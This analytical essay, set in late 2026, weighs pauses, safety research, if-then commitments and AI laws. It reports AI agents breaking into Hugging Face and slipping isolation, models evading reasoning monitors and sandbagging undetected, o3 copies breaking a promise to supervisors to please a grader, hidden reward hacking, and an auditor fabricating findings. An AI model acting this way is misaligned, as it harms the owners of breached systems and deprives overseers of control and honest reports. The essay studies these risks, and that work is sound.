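Staying ahead may not be enough. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 29% if the leader pauses alone for a year to do safety research. But this assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, for example by defending everyone against it. A two-year pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7% under this assumption but only to 79% without it, because the careless country still finishes its own system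 eventually.

The argument is weaker when a government limits the companies in its own country, since the law can bind both careless and careful ones. It is weaker still when applied to ordinary safety rules. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would cost American companies perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with an initial tenfold compute advantage over China. It adds that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one.

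The leading developers may not be more careful than their rivals. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents at OpenAI, one of the leading companies. If the leader and follower are about equally careless, a change of leader makes little difference to the risk of losing control, though who holds the power could still matter a great deal.

### What researchers can learn by waiting

Safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. Belrose argued that a pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models. Belrose's warning was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They produced mainly theory and toy experiments, much of which turned out to be irrelevant to modern AI.

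Amodei has the same objection to the pause proposed in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he now wants more time.

Anthropic's experiments with Claude Mythos 5 support Amodei, since no model from 2023 could have carried out the attack that the researchers reran. But they could study that attack only because Mythos 5 had already broken into a real system. Models seem to become most informative at about the time they become dangerous, so waiting for better ones could easily mean waiting too long. Amodei's view of 2023 is also convenient for him, since his company spent the next three years building stronger models.

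*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* turns this dilemma into a formula. The value of pausing for another month is roughly

m × A − w

where m is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces later risk, A is the total risk still ahead, and w is the risk of living with the current model for that month. Gan applies it to an 18-month period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%, which corresponds to an A of 1.386 at the start (1 − e^−1.386 = 0.75). A month of research reduces later risk by about 8.6%, and w starts at about 0.002. The first month of pause is therefore worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

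Pausing in a later month reduces the risk less, because by then part of the danger has passed and the current model is more dangerous to live with. From about month 16 onwards, pausing increases the risk.

Better models could make safety research more productive, which favours delaying a pause. Gan tests this by assuming that research is three times as productive at the end of the period as at the start, and that half of what researchers learn early on is useless by the end. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9. But even under these assumptions, which favour waiting, a pause at month 9 reduces the chance of catastrophe only slightly more than an immediate one, by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

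The risks and rates of learning in this model are guesses, and nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, stretching the same development from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario by about five percentage points, because people would be exposed to each dangerous AI system for longer. The model also starts much closer to late 2026 than to 2023, so it doesn't show whether Amodei is right about the earlier pause. It does suggest that someone who thinks time has now become valuable shouldn't wait much longer to use it.

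Slowing down repeatedly as new models appear may be a better use of that time than one long stop. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues that researchers need enough time at every stage to make the next generation of AI safe, even if AI systems do most of the work. Repeated slowdowns would also answer part of Belrose's objection, because researchers would keep getting stronger models to study.

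### How the 2023 warnings have held up

No government has imposed the kind of pause that Belrose warned about. Many of the predictions therefore remain untested, including an exodus of careless researchers and a culture war over when to end the pause. But events since then are relevant to several others:

| Belrose's view in 2023 | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments are very unlikely to agree on a global pause. | Right so far. |
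| Realistic proposals will leave out hardware. | Wrong about proposals: the draft treaty covers chips, and Sanders's moratorium bill covers data centres. Neither is in force. |
| Existing models will keep improving as people give them more compute for each task. | Broadly right: AI agents now work on single tasks for many hours. |
| Banned laboratories will use hardware in other countries remotely. | Plausible: Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that they couldn't import. |
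| Alignment is going well, and training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people. | Doubtful: the agents in the 2026 break-ins had gone through extensive training, though METR found no sign that they wished anyone harm. |
| Progress will be gradual unless a pause disrupts it. | Doubtful: Amodei reports drastically faster progress since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. |

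Belrose was more accurate about the practical difficulties of a pause than about how safe development would be without one, and the argument that a pause would backfire depends on both. If AI capabilities are already starting to advance in sudden jumps, a pause has less gradual progress to disrupt.

### Who would hold the power?

Enforcing a limit on AI requires power. Belrose thinks that the global institutions needed for a worldwide pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Narayanan makes a more moderate objection in slides for the World Bank. He argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power, and that trying to keep AI in a few hands would make any shock more sudden.

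The people who design a limit may profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei published his pacing plan while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't want Amodei to set its pace. A rule that kept every company in its present position would benefit whichever one was ahead. Even a fair licensing system could entrench the largest companies if smaller ones couldn't afford to comply.

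Limits on AI could be enforced by monitoring data centres rather than everyone's laptops. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. It estimates that the initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while other countries checked the results, so the plan needs no single global regulator.

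This would be much less intrusive than Belrose feared, at least at first. But inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters as training methods improved, so the surveillance objection is fairly weak against a limit of two or three years and much stronger against one meant to last for decades.

Developing AI without limits could concentrate power too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants slower and more transparent development partly to avoid "concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands", according to Rodriguez and Cox. Belrose similarly fears that a sudden leap in capabilities could give one or a few AIs immense power.

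An inspector who can switch off a data centre has far less power than someone who controls the only superintelligence. If superintelligence is close, limited inspection seems the smaller danger, provided that courts and rival governments can restrain the inspectors. If it is decades away, governments would be giving inspectors real power now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

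### Which limits are most likely to backfire?

The four objections apply to different kinds of limit:

| Objection | Counts most against | Counts little against |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Brief pauses that ignore chips and end all at once | Pacing, or pauses that end gradually |
| Careless developers take the lead | Unilateral limits that last longer than the lead | Mutual limits, or short pauses by a clear leader |
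| Lost learning | Pauses that start long before models are worth studying, or after they are already very dangerous | Slowdowns that leave researchers with informative models |
| Concentrated power | Permanent worldwide bans | Short national limits with independent oversight |

Only the objection about concentrated power applies to every enforceable limit, and its strength varies too much from one limit to another to rule them all out. The other three objections apply mainly to limits that are unilateral, brief or badly timed.

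Advocates of restraint still face the problem that fixing one fault in a limit can worsen another. Limits that include rival countries keep careless developers from taking the lead, but they require international enforcement. Limits that cover chip factories prevent an overhang, but they give inspectors more to control. A country that pauses alone can give its researchers better models to study by starting later, but if its rivals have been gaining on it, they will then need less time to catch up.

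## Can safety research reduce the risk without limiting development?

A method for making models safer can spread without any agreement, whereas a limit on AI works only if enough companies and governments obey it. The method's inventors can publish it, and a company that refuses to slow down may still adopt it, because customers don't want an AI that disobeys them. Safety research also addresses the source of the danger, while a pause leaves an unsafe design unsafe unless someone uses the time to learn how to fix it. Many opponents of restraint therefore want targeted safety work to come first.

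But a model that cheats without getting caught sells as well as an honest one, because customers can't see the fault. The case for relying on safety research therefore depends largely on whether researchers can find and remove hidden faults.

### Protective technology first

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper, which recommends that governments favour technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or replace it, as wind power replaces coal. Both papers also recommend delaying the dangerous technology where possible, which people leave out when they cite the idea as an alternative to restraint.

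In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up defensive technologies, an approach he called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He prefers defences that don't put anyone in charge of everyone else. In biosecurity, examples include air filters, better ventilation and tests that spot new diseases early. Suppose each person with a new virus infects 1.8 others on average. If cleaner air halves that to 0.9, the outbreak dies out, whether the virus came from an animal, a terrorist or an AI. In cyber defence, programmers can write software that a computer can prove free of certain flaws, or use AI to find and fix security holes before anyone exploits them.

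Attackers can use the same AI to look for security holes, though, and they need only one, while defenders have to update the systems at every hospital and power company. It is also hard to prepare defences against a superintelligence whose methods nobody can predict. Even Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, wrote in 2025 that if legal liability for AI developers proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

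### Training a model to behave

Alignment research tries to make the AI itself safe. Much of it concerns *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually a computer program, scores the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its high-scoring attempts.

Developers can use this to teach good conduct. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and found that its behavior also improved in situations outside the training. *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker ones on others. Samyani and Jozdien, who wrote the paper, suspect their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

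Current models behave well most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) called most of them "pretty well aligned" and said he would probably trust the considered values of one, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average human. But he was very worried about future models.

Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that safety will be harder to ensure in future because developers can safely test a model only in situations where it couldn't do much harm if it tried, but they need to know what it will do in situations where it could. His plan is to get the model to follow instructions in the safe situations, make sure it isn't faking compliance, learn how its behaviour carries over to new situations, and then give it instructions that forbid it to go rogue.

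The science that the third step needs barely exists. Researchers have no principled account of how training shapes behaviour in new settings, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in more than 100 different ways and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports on a contest to predict how training a language model to have more or less of one tendency would change 23 others. The leading entries scored about 0.3 (or 0.36 under more lenient scoring) on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 0.85 is the best possible score.

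Punishing bad behaviour can also backfire. If an automated monitor penalizes cheating during training, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses, a danger that *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) compares to natural selection. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from the cheating they detected, but confined that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted afterwards. This could remove even cheats the monitor had missed. They have tested this method only on small models with simple monitors.

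### Aiming at the grader

A capable model may work out that something is scoring it and aim for a high score instead of what its developers wanted. This is called *reward-seeking*. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number, but stray data in the request suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking is usually much harder to spot, because a reward-seeker and an aligned model behave the same as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, worked with OpenAI on copies of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. None had gone through safety training.

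The researchers took two copies from each point and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and transcripts of meetings. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, on a coding task that it couldn't finish without the tool. They broke the promise this often:

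| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model overwhelmingly did what it believed the grader would reward. It kept its promise when it believed honesty would score well, so good behaviour on a test may be weak evidence of what the model would do if it thought nobody was scoring it.

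The researchers also repeated the experiment with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the models increasingly followed the grader as training went on. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and a fictional European law, changed much less, so they weren't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

This is strong evidence about one training run, but the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The result may also not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no effect. Perhaps Olmo's reinforcement learning wasn't extensive enough, or the trend depends on how a company trains. Højmark and colleagues, in their summary of the research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026),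 expect reward-seeking to grow because every leading company is doing more reinforcement learning.

### Why some traits spread

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for studying why such traits become more common during training, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls *trait selection decomposition*. The framework measures the separate pressures that training puts on a trait, so researchers can try to change the pressures that favour bad traits instead of punishing the resulting behaviour. The team checked the framework against several models and training methods.

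The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea, which it borrows from population genetics. Each round of training strengthens a behaviour by an amount proportional to

π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour and Ā is how far above average those attempts score. A trick that appears in 1% of attempts and scores a full point above average therefore gets the same initial push as a habit that appears in 10% and scores a tenth of a point above. Developers can't dismiss a bad behaviour because it is rare when reinforcement learning begins.

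Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work on every kind of task, including reward-seeking. Suppose a company splits 10,000 rounds of training evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 rounds. With 1,000 kinds of task, that trick can earn reward in only 10 rounds, but working out what the grader will score highly can earn reward in all 10,000. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking came to dominate when training was varied enough, even when it started out very rare.

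Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by varying its training tasks. In a well-known experiment, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to run to the right instead. Developers can correct that by moving the coin around. They can't correct reward-seeking this way, because every kind of training task has a grader, and varying the tasks may even encourage reward-seeking.

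### Testing and looking inside

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Some models recognize when they are being tested, and a model that seeks reward may do well for the wrong reason. When Højmark and colleagues put the user's wishes in conflict with the grader's, one model wrote that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Tests also cover only existing models. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) makes tests Apollo Research's second priority, behind research into how training produces scheming, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do."

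*Interpretability* research tries to read a model's internal workings instead of relying on what it writes. Describing Owain Evans's work, Qureshi explains that researchers can compare a model's activity on examples with and without a trait such as flattery to find an internal signal for that trait, which they can then monitor or turn down. Højmark and colleagues cite two results from Anthropic. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal signal for the grader changed what the model did and lowered its score, which suggests that the signal was affecting its behaviour.

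That is an advance over asking a model about its motives. But the method works best when researchers already know what they are looking for, and failing to find a bad goal doesn't prove there isn't one. Researchers still can't fully understand these models. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarizes an unusually optimistic essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. In one open model, Cammarata found that about 90% of the neurons, the basic units of the network, seemed to have one main function. If that is true of other models, whole networks may be much easier to understand than most researchers thought, though Africa describes this as a working hypothesis.

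The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts, came out in February, before the summer's break-ins. It found that safeguards were improving but none was reliable alone, so developers should use several together. It also warned that testing models before release had become harder because more of them could distinguish tests from real use. Research published later in 2026 gives little reason to change that judgement.

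### Can AI do the safety research?

Human researchers may be too slow to keep up with AI systems that help build their successors. Many companies therefore hope to use AI for alignment research as well.

Researchers already use AI to look for faults in other AI models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to interview other models and uncover bad behaviours that the researchers had planted. At first, the auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included models without planted behaviours to discourage false findings. The small auditor eventually scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model.

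The researchers could grade those audits because they had planted the faults themselves. Nobody has a list of the faults in a new frontier model, and Rosu and Wang cite research in which existing auditing systems mostly failed against models trained to resist them. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of training an AI on a huge collection of experiments on another model, so that it could answer questions such as whether that model has a goal it wouldn't admit to. This was still a proposal in July 2026.

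AI that could do alignment research could probably also make AI more capable, and progress on capability is much easier to measure. A benchmark can show a capability gain overnight, but it might take years to expose the flaw in a convincing argument that a system is safe. There may still be some time to prepare, since *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot, though AI companies are getting a growing amount of help from their own models.

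### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety work could make things worse even if it succeeds for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she would still fall eventually, but from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse.

They apply this to AI with four premises:

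1. AI will eventually have a serious safety failure, which they define as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful by the time of the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people and the toll doubles every year. If safety work postpones the first failure from year two to year five, the toll rises from 40,000 to 320,000.

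Disaster may not be certain if safety research keeps reducing the risk. If the yearly risk started at 5% and halved every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening would be only about 10%. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because near-perfect safety requires a precision that destruction doesn't. Even if safeguards kept pace with the danger on average, they would sometimes fall behind. They are probably right that no safeguard can be perfect forever, but if the remaining risk is small, people may have centuries to find better safeguards or stop building stronger systems.

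The second premise is false beyond a certain point if the damage AI can do has a maximum, much as a fall from 2,000 feet is no worse than one from 1,000. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument would then apply only until AI reaches that maximum. Once a failure would kill everyone, postponing it gives people more years to live. They reply that AI might do something worse than killing everyone, such as torturing people for ever. If it couldn't, their argument would count least against research on the most dangerous systems.

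The third premise treats the first failure as if it were the only one. Cappelen and colleagues raise this problem with the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, they clearly should, even though the first successful attack will then be 15 times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI disasters aren't fixed in advance, and that a small early one might frighten people into preventing a larger one.

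That is the most plausible part of the philosophers' case, but research can provide warnings as well as accidents can. Højmark and colleagues found an alarming trend without anyone dying. Safety research that exposes a danger can make people more cautious, though work that merely hides the symptoms would have the effect the philosophers fear. Some measures also soften a fall while delaying it. The philosophers give the example of handles fixed to the cliff, which help the climber up but also give her something to grab when she slips.

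Nobody in the story suggests helping the climber down, either. Anyone who believes that failure is certain and gets worse with height should want her to stop climbing. Cappelen and colleagues say the implications could include a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. Their argument therefore gives poor support to anyone who wants to develop AI at full speed, with or without safety research.

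### Preventing accidents or using them

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the worry about warnings further in their paper on survival stories. They call ordinary safety work "accident prevention" and suggest that campaigners might do better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred find this ethically doubtful, since it would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come. The strategy may also fail, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough to defeat humanity, leaving campaigners with no earlier accident to use.

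Their alternative is to use public anger over lost jobs, which they think could unite workers across borders behind a ban. They suggest that campaigners might need to support faster automation for a while so that workers feel the harm. This has much the same ethical problem. They admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, and that a movement would lose credibility if people found out it had encouraged the harm. Campaigners would be far more credible after an accident if they had tried to prevent it.

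### When safety sells

A more practical objection is that safety methods make AI more useful, so companies build and sell more of it. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to help train it. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want. Sterri and Skjelbred say that it and similar techniques were arguably crucial to AI's commercial success.

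If a new safety method halves the risk from each use of a model but triples the amount of use, the total risk rises by half. The method may also attract investors, who then pay for a more powerful model. The research can still be worthwhile, since an unreliable model in wide use would be worse. Some safety research also has much less commercial value. A test that finds hidden goals, for example, may delay a product without making it any better for customers. Such work is the least likely to speed up AI, but companies also have the least reason to fund it.

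Reliable figures for safety spending are scarce, because companies rarely say how they divide their research budgets and much of the work serves both safety and capabilities. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, estimated that AI safety made up about 2% of published AI research between 2017 and 2022. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported the following year, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, that it had never received close to that amount.

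Spending more on safety would affect development. If a company with a fixed amount of compute raised the share it spent on safety from 5% to 30%, the compute left for everything else would fall from 95% to 70% of the total, a cut of about a quarter. Its managers would have to decide whether to accept that cut while their competitors did not.

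## What can rules achieve without limiting the pace of development?

A rule can spare managers that decision by requiring every competitor to do the same safety work. Governments can make companies test their models, publish their safety plans and report accidents, while leaving them free to improve the models as fast as they like. Legislators agree on such rules more easily than on a pause because they don't first have to settle how likely a catastrophe is.

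### If this, then that

Under an *if-then commitment*, if a test shows that a model has a given dangerous capability, specified safeguards must be in place before work continues. Someone who thinks no model will ever have that capability can expect to give up little by accepting the commitment, which still offers some protection to those who expect the capability next year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this to three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could help an expert create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. A Critical model also needs safeguards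 during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

An if-then commitment therefore avoids slowing development only while safeguards keep up with capabilities. When safeguards fall behind, the commitment requires a pause, just when the company has a powerful new model it wants to sell.

### What became of the promises to stop

Anthropic made the first well-known commitment of this kind in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. Three months later, OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to develop a model further only if its risk was "high" or below once safeguards were in place. Meta promised in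 2025 to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, unless it could reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" weakens that promise a lot, since two companies with equally dangerous models could each argue that the other's model enables the same attack.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. One executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast" and preferred a more flexible response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with provisions for external review. Time also reported that Anthropic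 made a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

It is reasonable to worry that pausing alone would help less careful rivals. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and the purpose of promising in advance was to bind the company once competition made stopping harder. Critics took the change as proof that such promises are worthless. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

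The narrower promise could still matter, because Anthropic was arguably in the lead by September. But Anthropic's leaders would decide whether both conditions held, and they can also change the policy. The company issued three more versions by the end of May.

### Astra reaches the top of the scale

OpenAI faced the same test that summer with Astra, a separate model from those that attacked Hugging Face. The 2025 framework counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Astra reached that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it, though *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, had called it "extremely high" at the time of publication.

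| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
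| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The commitment had some effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research while engineers cut off risky work from the internet and extended their monitoring. The company previously didn't monitor some training and testing with tools. It now requires automated systems to look for unauthorized behaviour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this takes extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, the company can then do about 17% less of the monitored work, so even a rule that doesn't directly limit pace can slow a company down.

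OpenAI also published evidence that the safeguards worked. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which agents faced extremely hard tasks and had a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, tried to break in in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59%.

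But one important safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of the model's written reasoning, became less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules on its own, but by releasing a more dangerous model with less readable reasoning, the company is relying heavily on its other tests.

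Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. It paused parts of Astra's development but never all of it, and it applied the Critical label only on the day it declared the safeguards sufficient. On a strict reading, the duty to halt may never have begun. On a more generous reading, OpenAI acted before it was sure and stopped whatever it considered unsafe. The Dukakis Institute credits the company with disclosing "unusually well, including facts against its own interest", but complains that nobody outside can say how OpenAI's Critical level compares with any other developer's models.

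OpenAI can also change the rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise much. In August 2026, with its first model at the top of the scale, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There are good reasons to rewrite a document whose main ideas date from 2023, and the 2025 revision even made the Critical cyber threshold easier to reach, by replacing "all software projects" with "many" well-defended systems. Still, a limit is a weak constraint if the company can change it once a model reaches it.

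OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement may come too late. A model can count as Critical if it speeds up the company's progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. After three months at that speed, OpenAI would have made 15 months of 2024-pace progress before the rule applied. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes an earlier threshold, reached when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person two months.

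### The White House Accord

The American government responded to the summer's break-ins by asking companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The title is misleading because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

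Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
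3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards. The accord creates no legal duties but does not rule out later laws, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

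Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices, and that they don't always work. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a mechanism for isolating its models from the web, but a model got around it. An auditor who checked only that the existing monitors were working would also have missed the training runs that had no monitors.

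The fourth layer may be the most useful. Basu writes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. Staff with a direct line to independent directors would at least have had someone else to warn. But directors owe duties to the company, and the accord doesn't require them to tell the public anything.

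An earlier federal scheme is just as opaque. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for the government to review frontier models. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it an important step but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". Three months later the framework was still confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a company has to show the government or what happens if a model does badly.

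### The laws behind the promises

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into law, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes.

| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
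| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties usually starting at 10²⁵ operations | Document every model; for the most powerful, also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

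The two American laws mainly punish false statements and failures to disclose, and don't specify how safe a model has to be. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and New York's legislature passed a similar ban before the governor negotiated its removal. Under SB 53, a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause promise in February, after the law took effect, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

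The European law goes further by requiring companies to reduce the risks they find, and its fines are large enough to matter. A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to €600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the same company takes in about every half hour. American fines alone are a weak deterrent, though few companies would want customers and investors to read that they had lied about safety.

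All three laws would have been hard to apply to the summer's break-ins. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. SB 53 does cover internal use, and it requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in it. But developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. They also have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute whether that provision applied.

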